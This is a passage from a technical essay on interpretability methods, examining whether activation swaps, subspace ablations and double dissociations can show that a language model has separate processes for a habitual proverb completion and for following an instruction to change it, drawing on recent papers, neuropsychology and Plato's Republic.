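*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a similar problem in language models and called it an *interpretability illusion*. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. The three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

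Suppose the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$. An experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, which means replacing their sum and keeping their difference. The sum goes from 1 to 5, so each unit rises by 2, and the hidden layer changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit, which hasn't changed. This result required both the disconnected unit, which carried the information about the source, and the dormant unit, which affected the output.

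Transformers have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward block (MLP) has 3,072 hidden units but adds a 768-dimensional vector to the residual stream, so its hidden activations can vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing that vector.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. Swapping along the direction learned in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, and swapping the block's entire activation increased the lead by 8%. A direction in the residual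 stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after they removed a comparable part. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

Wu, Geiger and several co-authors, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they argue that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later weights map to zero, and that there is no reason to expect a genuine representation to avoid those directions. As evidence, they apply the removal test to the third unit of the copying network. The part of its direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the only unit that carries the signal would fail the test.

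This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the suspicious direction also passes, because only one direction can affect the output in a single-output network, and both remainders lie along that direction. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit keeps 20%. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network, so the reply's general point still holds.

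Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps along the MLP direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction in its lead. That is true, but GPT-2's average lead was about 3.5 logits, or 33 to 1, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that can't change the answer alone may still matter.

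The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may learn only to return the source's answer, which is the trivial model that fits any layer.

Both sides accept that the same activations can support more than one description. Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a "ground truth" explanation, and that rotating the copying network's hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. They also concede that the MLP might contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel each other out. They think this unlikely, partly because random weights also work, and partly because the same cancellation would have to occur in every MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream.

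That argument is good for the order of names but weaker for instruction overrides, because under the two-process hypothesis two signals do push in opposite directions. An experimenter can't dismiss opposing signals as implausible without assuming that the hypothesis is false. The control with random weights doesn't have this weakness. If a search finds a "habit" direction just as easily in a block with random weights, finding one in the trained block is little evidence that training put it there.

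### Departures from normal activations

The dormant unit in the copying network takes the value 2 during the swap, although it is 0 on every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that many interventions produce activations that a network doesn't produce by itself. The geometry makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Such combinations are certain to stay inside the normal region only if it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues found such departures in all three common methods they measured, including a version of distributed alignment search.

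Departures from normal activations are often harmless. If a change affects nothing later in the network, it can't explain why the swap succeeded. The *pernicious* departures activate a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that puts an input in class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$. The normal activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit is 0 for all four.

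An experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each of the two class B activations, and the network then classifies both as class A. The first activation becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ and produces this output only through the third hidden unit, which no normal input activates. The second produces it through the first hidden unit, which some real members of class A also use. If the interventions are scored only on outputs, both count as equal successes.

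Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. The third unit is as good as the first for controlling the output, but only the first supports a claim about how the network normally reaches its answer. The claim that an override contains a habit process is a claim about how the network normally reaches its answer.

Grant and colleagues partly address this by training the map to keep the swapped activations close to normal ones that have the intended values. In an artificial classification task, the average departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of interchange intervention accuracy. The swap in network C produces $(1,-1,0,1)$, which is far from $(0,0,1,0)$, the normal activations with the instruction and no cue. The training would therefore penalize the swap in C but not those in A or B, which always produce the activations of a real input. Grant and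 colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no principled way to identify which departures are harmful.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations identifies interventions that succeed through unrelated pathways. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which activation swaps depended on them. In one task, a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Two common measures of distance did worse than chance at picking out the successful swaps that relied on an added pathway. If anything, those swaps stayed closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did.

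Trained maps were especially prone to this. On this task, for three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. The search rewards any direction that produces the right output, so it uses whatever pathways are available.

Liu and Chen propose a different check, which holds each later unit within the range it has on normal prompts that give the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The check worked well when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Network C shows both cases. After the swap above, holding $n_{10}$ between 0 and 1 returns it to 0 and $d$ to 1, which exposes the false success. The check fails when $(0,1)$ is the base and the cue is swapped in. The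 units for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are then both 1, and $d = 3 - 2 = 1$, as the two-process model predicts. No input activates those two units together, but the check misses this because each is within its range. The only unit out of range is $n_{00}$, and correcting it changes nothing because its weight is 0.

Planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed through an unrelated pathway, but they don't show how often this happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on units outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in one demanding test on Qwen2.5-7B. In that test, Liu and Chen searched for a way to control whether a verb was singular or plural, but excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures exclude pathways whose individual units all stay within their normal range, so the true rates could be higher.

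Tests of whole circuits can also give high scores to circuits that aren't the model's actual mechanism. These tests usually measure how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour when the experimenter replaces all activations outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that some score higher than the known mechanism while reproducing much less of the model's behaviour on new inputs. This happened even when the replacement activations came from other real prompts.

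### Parasite features

A false success doesn't require a dormant pathway. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions that are both active in normal use. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. The map uses the first to control the second, which creates a variable called a *parasite feature*.

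An imaginary model matches verbs to subjects correctly, so that "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". It is then given an extra neuron that is $-1$ for a masculine subject and $+1$ for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction controls the verb. Its value is $-1$ for singular subjects, and the model prefers "are" once the value exceeds 0.5. A map can read the gender neuron and write to the verb direction. When an experimenter swaps "gender" from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", the gender reading rises by 2. The map adds 2 to the verb direction, raising it from $-1$ to $+1$, and the model now prefers "are". By this test, the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, though neither English nor the model has such a rule.

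For any linear map, swapping one re-described variable changes the activations in two steps. It measures the difference between source and base along one direction, then adds that amount of another. If $p$ is the direction that separates the inputs and $s$ is the steering direction, and the two are at right angles, the map can be chosen so that

$$n' = n_b + \big(p\cdot(n_s - n_b)\big)\,(p + \lambda s)$$

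The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly a difference along $p$ moves the activations along $s$. It has to be large enough that a swap between the two groups always changes the output, and small enough that a swap within a group never does. Suppose the groups lie beyond $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ along $p$, and two members of one group differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Along $s$, let $\theta$ be the threshold for steering the output in either direction, $M$ the largest normal value, and $\gamma$ the smallest gap between a normal value and a threshold. A suitable $\lambda$ exists if

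$$\frac{M + \theta}{2\delta} < \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}$$

and any value between the two sides will do. So what matters is that the groups are tight and far apart. The condition doesn't mention whether the model ever uses $p$ to decide anything about $s$.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that a false algorithm linking the two directions is then an abstraction of the network. This conclusion also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nobody swaps anything, a condition their theorem omits. The imaginary model fails this condition because it correctly follows "the woman" with "is". A swap between two sentences about women leaves "is" in place, but the false rule requires "are". For instruction overrides, this gap offers no more protection than it did with unrestricted maps.

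Rotations are safer because they have to measure and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference. They still aren't completely safe, since Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, roughly that the groups differ more along $p$ than the activations vary along $s$.

### Gender, verbs and carried ones

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues looked for the false gender rule in Pythia-1b. Their maps applied a rotation and then stretched two of the resulting coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Because the model doesn't follow the rule, they measured how far a swap shifted the odds of a singular versus a plural verb. The flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, more consistently than rotations did.

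The result also held in Qwen2-1.5b, where the best flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT2-medium, the best rotation and the best flexible map each multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting maps to rotations gave no protection.

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite wouldn't mislead anyone. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the "carry-one" variable in a published benchmark for interpretability methods. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it may compute whether the ones digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, carry a one to the tens. Rotations had failed to find this variable. Replacing its value in $27 + 64$ with its value from $18 + 11$, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The flexible maps produced this change,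 most successfully in layer 20.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that the variable is a parasite. First, they moved prompts to many points in the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output.

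Second, they removed both coordinates from the residual stream. The model still answered 98.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. If the model relied on these coordinates to carry the one, accuracy should have fallen much further.

Third, they trained the same kind of map to add or subtract other numbers. They could make the presence of a carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Addition doesn't involve a carry worth 7, for example, so success with 10 is very little evidence of how the model adds.

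None of these checks is conclusive. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components may compensate when an experimenter removes part of a network, so the network can be using a variable even if removing it does little damage. The loss of 0.3 points was also more than twice the spread for random removals, so the network may make some use of the coordinates. Stretching changes angles, which makes right angles hard to interpret afterward. The third result shows that the test is too easy to pass, but a true variable may pass it as well as false ones. Sutter and colleagues also say that the model may still represent the carry in a non-linear way.

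A deeper difficulty with the definition is that a parasite feature must join two directions that "operate independently" in the model, and Sutter and colleagues admit that it is "non-trivial" to say what this means. They offer two conditions, either of which should usually be enough. Either the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, as gender and verb number do, or moving along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. A variable that meets neither condition could still be a parasite.

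### When a map assembles the habit variable

The first of those conditions can't help with instruction overrides. "Absence makes the heart grow" and "fonder" are closely related in the training data, so a map that joins a direction for the proverb to a direction for the word will look sensible even if the network never uses the resulting "habit" variable as a unit.

Network B shows how this can happen without any abnormal activations. Its output is $v = 3c - 2r$, and $u = 3c + 2r$ affects nothing. To swap $h = (u+v)/2$, the map has to read $u$, because no linear function of $v$ alone separates the cue from the instruction. It then writes the result to $v$. If $u is fixed at 0, all the network's outputs stay the same, but the swaps fail. For example, with base $(1,1)$ and source $(0,0)$, the map reads $h = 0.5$ and $i = -0.5$ from the base, replaces $h$ with 0, and produces $d = 0.5$ instead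 of $-2$.

The cue does add 3 to B's output, so the map is right about the size of the cue's influence. But the map's separation of that influence from the instruction's comes from the inert unit. The table compares this deletion test with the two earlier tests of linear swaps.

| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swaps give the predicted outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| They still do after deletion of any unit that can't affect the output | yes | no | yes |
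| Every swap produces activations that some input produces | yes | yes | no |

A process needs an intermediate variable through which it affects the output, and B's output doesn't depend on any variable that carries the habit alone. Wu and colleagues could reply that the information in $u$ is still in the network, and that B represents the cue and the instruction separately whether or not it uses the separation, but separate representation alone doesn't meet this requirement.

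In a language model, later components respond at least slightly to almost everything, so an experimenter will rarely find a unit as clearly inert as $u$. A more practical control follows from the experiment with carried ones. After training a map to make the proverb opening control the choice between "fonder" and "heavy", the experimenter could train the same kind of map, on the same prompts, to make the opening control the choice between two unrelated words, such as "Tuesday" and "bicycle". If the second map succeeds as often as the first, the first map's success is no evidence of a habit process. If only the first map succeeds, the network itself probably links the proverb to "fonder", though the experimenter would still have to show that this link is separate from the network's response to the instruction. The same control would suit experiments that steer a model between conflicting instructions.

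## Double dissociation as evidence of separate processes

Neuropsychologists can't swap activations between runs as researchers can in a neural network, so they have usually looked for separate processes by studying brain damage. If one patient has lost function A but kept function B, and another has lost B but kept A, the two cases form a *double dissociation*. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from such cases that A and B depend on separate parts of the brain.

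One patient who has lost one ability but kept another isn't enough to show that the two rely on separate processes. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains why with the example of a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities depend on the knee, but running demands more of it. A second patient who could run but not walk would rule out this explanation. In practice, neuropsychologists also accept pairs of patients with both functions impaired, as long as each patient is much worse at a different one.

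### Changing one process without the other

Damage is only one way to change a process. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, proposes the broader rule that two mental processes are separate if each can be changed without changing the other. This rule applies independent alterability to the mind. To show that two processes are separate, an experimenter needs two factors, F and G, and four results: F changes process A, F does not change process B, G changes B, and G does not change A. The results must also be general, so the test fails if G leaves A unchanged at one level of F but changes it at another.

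Often the experimenter has only one measure, to which both processes contribute. The lead of "fonder" over "heavy", $d$, is an example. Sternberg points out that the experimenter then also needs a rule for how the contributions combine, such as addition. But *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson's comment on Sternberg's later work, argues that additive effects on a single measure give no evidence about whether more than one module is involved. The toy networks support this, since the effects of the cue and the instruction add up perfectly in all three.

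Sternberg also distinguishes between separating two tasks and separating two processes within one task. Neuropsychological double dissociations usually separate tasks, which reveals much less about how either task works. The two approaches have led to different conclusions about sleep loss. Experiments that divided a single task into stages suggested that sleep loss impairs identifying a stimulus but not selecting a response. Researchers who compared many tasks found impairments across a wide range of them and concluded that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Sternberg suggests that every task with measurable performance may involve some perception. If so, sleep loss could impair every task by affecting perception alone, and failing to find an unaffected task would not show that the mind is a single process.

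### Opposite deficits from one system

The best-known objection to double dissociation comes from a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Damage to the connections leaving the spelling layer mostly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to a loop that cleaned up the meanings mostly impaired performance on concrete ones. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two copies of the network damaged in the same pathway could therefore show a double dissociation.

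Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, in which 51 spelling units connect directly to 113 meaning units, and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 damaged copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

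*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes results that look like double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. With enough random lesions, a few will by chance impair one function more than the other, and a few will do the reverse. Anyone who met one patient with each kind of damage would report a double dissociation. Sternberg mentions a counter-argument by Bullinaria and Chater that this happens only in relatively small networks. The problem is easier to avoid with networks than with patients, because an experimenter can damage the same component many times and report every result.

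Repetition doesn't remove the whole difficulty, though. In Malharin and colleagues' network, damage to the links among meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more, so the two locations produced opposite deficits on average, not just in a few copies. The locations do seem to have different functions, but neither is a process for concrete words or for abstract words, since both kinds of word use both sets of connections.

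Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object more generally that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. For example, a language model might have one internal variable that sets how strongly it responds to anything resembling an instruction. At a medium setting, the model completes ordinary proverbs correctly and also changes the ending when asked. At a low setting, it still completes proverbs but ignores the instructions. At a high setting, it follows instructions but also responds as if ordinary prompts contained them, and so gets ordinary proverbs wrong, which means that one variable can produce both deficits. Lou and colleagues' steering vector, which could shift Memo Trap answers towards either ending, worked rather like this variable, so their result is compatible with a single process.

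Dunn and Kirsner suggest looking instead for a *reversed association*, any non-monotonic relation between the scores on two tasks. For example, both scores might rise from the first condition to the second, then one might rise and the other fall from the second to the third. A single adjustable quantity can't produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases. This is a better test for more than one adjustable quantity, but it doesn't show that those quantities are processes. Network C, the lookup table, could produce a reversed association because its output weights can change separately.

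The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that, as a general principle, double dissociation can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. His example is a *single* dissociation: some people with dyslexia can read whole familiar words but have trouble with invented ones, which is hard to explain with some connectionist models of reading. A deficit is informative when a rival model implies that it shouldn't occur, whether or not a second patient shows the reverse.

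### Deleting units from the toy networks

The three toy networks show what this kind of evidence can and can't distinguish. The table gives the effects of the cue and the instruction on $d$ after deleting a single unit (fixing its activation at 0). Each pair of numbers gives the effect without the other input, then with it.

| Deleted unit | Effect of the cue | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
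| None (A, B or C) | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |
| A: $h$ | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A: $i$ | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B: $u$ | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |
| B: $v$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C: $n_{10}$ | 0, 3 | −2, 1 |
| C: $n_{01}$ | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| C: $n_{11}$ | 3, 2 | −2, −3 |

Network A gives a double dissociation. Deleting $h$ abolishes the cue's effect and leaves the instruction's unchanged, and deleting $i$ does the reverse. In B, one deletion changes nothing and the other abolishes both effects. In C, deleting $n_{00}$ changes nothing because its weight is 0, and each of the other deletions disturbs both effects. Deleting C's units in groups doesn't separate the two effects either. For example, without $n_{10}$ and $n_{11}$, the two units that respond to the cue, the instruction has no effect when the cue is present.

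A less careful experiment would find a double dissociation in C. Suppose the experimenter measures the habit only on prompts without an instruction, and the response to the instruction only on prompts without the cue. Deleting $n_{10}$ then reduces the habit from 3 to 0 and leaves the instruction's effect at −2. Deleting $n_{01}$ reduces the instruction's effect to 0 and leaves the habit at 3. On these two tasks, the lookup table gives the same results as network A. But neither deletion affects the override, which depends on $n_{11}$, so "fonder" still leads by 1 when both inputs are present.

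Sternberg's demand for generality prevents this mistake by requiring the experimenter to measure each effect with and without the other input. For a language model, that means testing each deletion on four kinds of prompt: the opening of a proverb alone, an instruction with an unfamiliar opening, both together, and neither.

### Units, rotations and linear maps

Network B fails the deletion test because its units mix the two influences, although a rotation separates them. Trained networks often mix functions this way too. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) therefore looks for double dissociations at three levels. At the *unit* level, the two functions must depend on different neurons. At the *orthogonal* level, the experimenter may rotate the activations before looking for a dissociation. At the *linear* level, the experimenter may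 also stretch and skew them, within a limit on how unevenly different directions are stretched.

In each case, a matrix $Q$ re-describes the activations $n$ and divides the result into three blocks:

$$Qn = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. To ablate A, Saha and colleagues apply $Q$, set $z_A$ to zero, convert back with $Q^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network.

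They did this in recurrent networks, which update the same units repeatedly over time. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks with over 95% accuracy. For the main comparison, they chose two tasks that seem to share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. To find $Q$, they trained it together with two linear readouts, one for each block, to minimise the loss

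$$e_A + e_B + \lambda p$$

Here $e_A$ is the error on task A when its readout receives only $z_A$, and $e_B$ is the error on task B when its readout receives only $z_B$. The penalty $p$ is specific to each level, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This objective rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its task but doesn't penalise it for containing information about the other task, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a double dissociation.

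They measured the dissociation with an index based on drops in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(k_A, k_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in performance on tasks A and B when the task's own block is ablated, and $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the drops when the other task's block is ablated. The index compares the smaller of $s_A$ and $s_B$ with the larger of $k_A$ and $k_B$, so a selective ablation of one block can't compensate for an ablation of the other that is not selective.

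The results depended on the type of unit. A *tanh* unit levels off at both ends of its range, while a *softplus* unit stays near zero for low inputs and then rises. In softplus networks, 74% of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, and the index was already 0.59 at the unit level. In tanh networks, only 30% of units were specialised, and the table shows how the index changed with the type of re-description.

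| Re-description of the tanh network | DDI |
|---|---|
| None: units ranked by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.00 |
| None: trained search for the best groups of units | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.47 |

An experimenter who ablated only neurons would have concluded that these two tasks use the same processes. Saha and colleagues got the higher figures from real ablations on trials they had not used to find the map, so the figures are good evidence that the network can lose much of its ability at one task while keeping more of it at the other.

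A low index doesn't show the opposite, because the search may have missed a better map. In the softplus networks, the index was 0.73 for rotations and 0.70 for linear maps. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map would score at least 0.73, and the search must have missed it.

Each network in a second set of tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, as if from moving, coloured dots, plus a signal indicating which feature to report. Linear maps separated the two, but units and rotations did not. The intact networks reported each feature correctly about 87% of the time. Without the motion block, accuracy was 51% for motion and 84% for colour. Without the colour block, it was 85% for motion and 56% for colour. These averages give an index of about $0.31 - 0.04 = 0.27$. This is a strong dissociation, since guessing would give 50% accuracy and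 an index above about 0.37 would therefore require a network to do worse than chance.

These experiments also show that a network can hold information it doesn't depend on. Standard regression found one direction that predicted motion and another that predicted colour, each accounting for more than three quarters of the variation. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

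### Whether the search creates the separation

Saha and colleagues saved a version of each map every 100 rounds of training if it beat earlier versions on a stand-in for the index, so they selected the maps partly for the separation they were looking for. This is acceptable if the question is whether *any* suitable map exists, but it makes controls more important.

The controls on the motion and colour networks are convincing as far as they go. Random maps that stretched the activations as unevenly as the learned ones had an average index of 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the true answers. In the networks with 11 tasks, the method also failed to separate two tasks when one was a delayed version of the other, with a best index of 0.05 for softplus and 0.00 for tanh. These results show that flexible maps don't separate just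 any two things an experimenter names.

But a map can separate two real influences in a network that has no separate process for either. Network C is an example, and a rotation is enough. Write its units in the order $(n_{00}, n_{10}, n_{01}, n_{11})$ and take two directions at right angles:

$$a = (-1,\,2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad b = (1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1), \qquad a + b = (0,\,3,\,-2,\,1)$$

The sum is C's list of output weights. If an experimenter removes the part of the activations that lies along $a$, the network behaves as if its weights were $b$. The cue then has no effect, but the instruction still lowers $d$ by 2, turning a lead of 1 for "fonder" into a deficit of 1. Removing the part along $b$ eliminates the instruction's effect and leaves the cue's at 3. After a rotation, the lookup table therefore gives as clean a double dissociation as network A.

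Shuffling the labels would not expose this, because the directions do follow the real cue and the real instruction. It can be detected from the activations. When the experimenter removes $a$ during an override, C's units become $(0.2, -0.4, 0.2, 0.6)$, which no input produces. By contrast, deleting $h$ from network A leaves exactly the activations that a prompt without the cue produces. A double dissociation between subspaces therefore needs the same checks as a successful swap, including checks for parasite features, which are variables that a linear map assembles from unrelated directions.

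The recurrent networks also differ from an override because the ablations separate tasks that occur on different trials, where an input tells the network which of the 11 to perform. The index for motion and colour is closer to an override, since the evidence for both features is present at once. But it measures how well the network reports the feature the signal selects, not whether the other feature still influences the answer.

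### Syntax and meaning in language models

According to the paper's abstract, syntax and semantics in language models also "dissociate under subspace ablation". However, Saha and colleagues evaluated the language models by retrieval and did no ablation on them. Their discussion describes removing a subspace and measuring the effect on behaviour as a next step for the vision and language models.

They averaged the activations near the end of a model over all the words of a sentence, and trained $Q$ on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence with the same grammatical structure but different words. The training objective pulled the original and the paraphrase together in the "semantic" block, and the original and the sentence with the same structure together in the "syntactic" block, while pushing other sentences away. For each of 627 new sentences, they then checked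 which sentences were nearest in each block.

In Pythia-410M, a linear map separated syntax from semantics well. The semantic block found a sentence with the same structure only about 6% as often as the syntactic block did, and the syntactic block found a paraphrase about a third as often as the semantic block did. Groups of single units did much worse, and in GPT-2 XL they didn't separate syntax from semantics at all.

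Part of this result follows from the training method. The two blocks can't overlap because each has its own coordinates, which Saha and colleagues write ensures geometric separation "by construction". The objective also directly rewards the syntactic block for ignoring differences in meaning and the semantic block for ignoring differences in structure. But training doesn't guarantee the method's success on new sentences, so the activations must contain information about structure and meaning that a linear map can separate. The paraphrases often share words with the original, which may explain some of the success with meaning.

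The language results are a form of probing. They show that someone outside the model can read structure and meaning separately, but not that the model processes them separately. Averaging over words weakens the evidence for separate processing further, because the experimenters compute the average and the model doesn't use it to predict anything. The controls with shuffled labels were also run on the recurrent networks and an image model, not on language models. The tanh networks are better evidence for the claim that a language model contains separable processes, but they show only that such separation can exist without being visible in any single neuron.

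### Independent, redundant and mutually dependent parts

Deleting parts one at a time shows little about how they depend on each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mouse experiment from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neural activity on both sides of its premotor cortex predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity independently, both might hold the same plan redundantly, or each might need the other.

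When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The plan therefore didn't depend on uninterrupted activity on both sides, and the silenced side seems to have needed the intact one to recover. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are coupled and partly redundant, since either can maintain the plan and each can restore the other.

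Similar arrangements would mislead an experimenter looking for the processes behind an override. If two attention heads could each produce the whole push towards "fonder", deleting either one would change nothing, and only deleting both would show that they produce the habit. One process can also depend on the other. Suppose the network follows the instruction by reading the signal for "fonder" and reducing it. Deleting the habit would then also remove the instruction's effect, while deleting the response to the instruction would leave the habit intact. This is a single dissociation, even though the network has a separate variable for each influence. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to delete components both singly and together.

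The number of components can also vary between networks that do a task about equally well. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. One run carried the answer to a task in a single attention head and another in five, with accuracies of 99% and 97%. Five heads that carry one answer aren't five processes, and a deletion that abolishes a response in one model may do little in another that differs only in its seed.

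A large effect can also be misleading. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate disruption to disturbances in other circuits that receive signals from the region. In language models, the effect of ablating an attention head can be misleadingly small because later components can partly compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. A deletion that changes nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the component had no role.

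## What literal conflict between two processes requires

A network can contain two separate processes that never conflict. Suppose a prompt asks for a quote that ends in "fonder" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". A process for completing proverbs and a process for following instructions would both promote "fonder". They would conflict if the prompt asked for "heavy" instead, but they would be equally distinct in both cases. A double dissociation or a successful set of interchange interventions can therefore show, at most, that a network contains two processes that could conflict. Plato argued in the opposite direction, from inner conflict to separate parts of the soul.

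### Plato's archer and spinning top

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Socrates asks whether people learn, get angry and feel hunger with different parts of the soul or with the whole soul each time. He answers with a principle, which in Benjamin Jowett's translation (Project Gutenberg) is roughly that nothing can act in contrary ways with the same part of itself, at the same time and in relation to the same thing. When a thirsty man refuses to drink, something draws him towards the drink and something holds him back. By the principle, these must be different parts of him, which Socrates calls desire and reason. He compares the man to an archer, who pushes the bow with one hand and pulls with the other.

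The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* lists three ways a soul could have opposing attitudes without breaking the principle. The attitudes might occur at different times, even in rapid alternation, which is how Hobbes explained mental conflict. They might concern different things, as when someone wants both champagne and a martini. Or they might be opposed in different respects.

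Much depends on what counts as a different respect. Socrates imagines an objector who says that a top spinning on one spot is both at rest and in motion. Socrates replies that its axis stands still while its circumference goes round. Scholars disagree about whether he means two parts of the top or two respects in which to describe it. Translators differ too, with Jowett writing "in the same part" and the version on Contextus "in the same respect".

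The archer's hands are parts in a strong sense, because someone could tie one and the other could still push. The axis of a top is only a line through it, and nobody can remove it and leave the rest spinning. If every respect counts as a part, any network that responds to two inputs has two parts, including network C, the lookup table. If only parts like the archer's hands count, Plato needs a further argument that desire and reason are like the hands rather than the axis.

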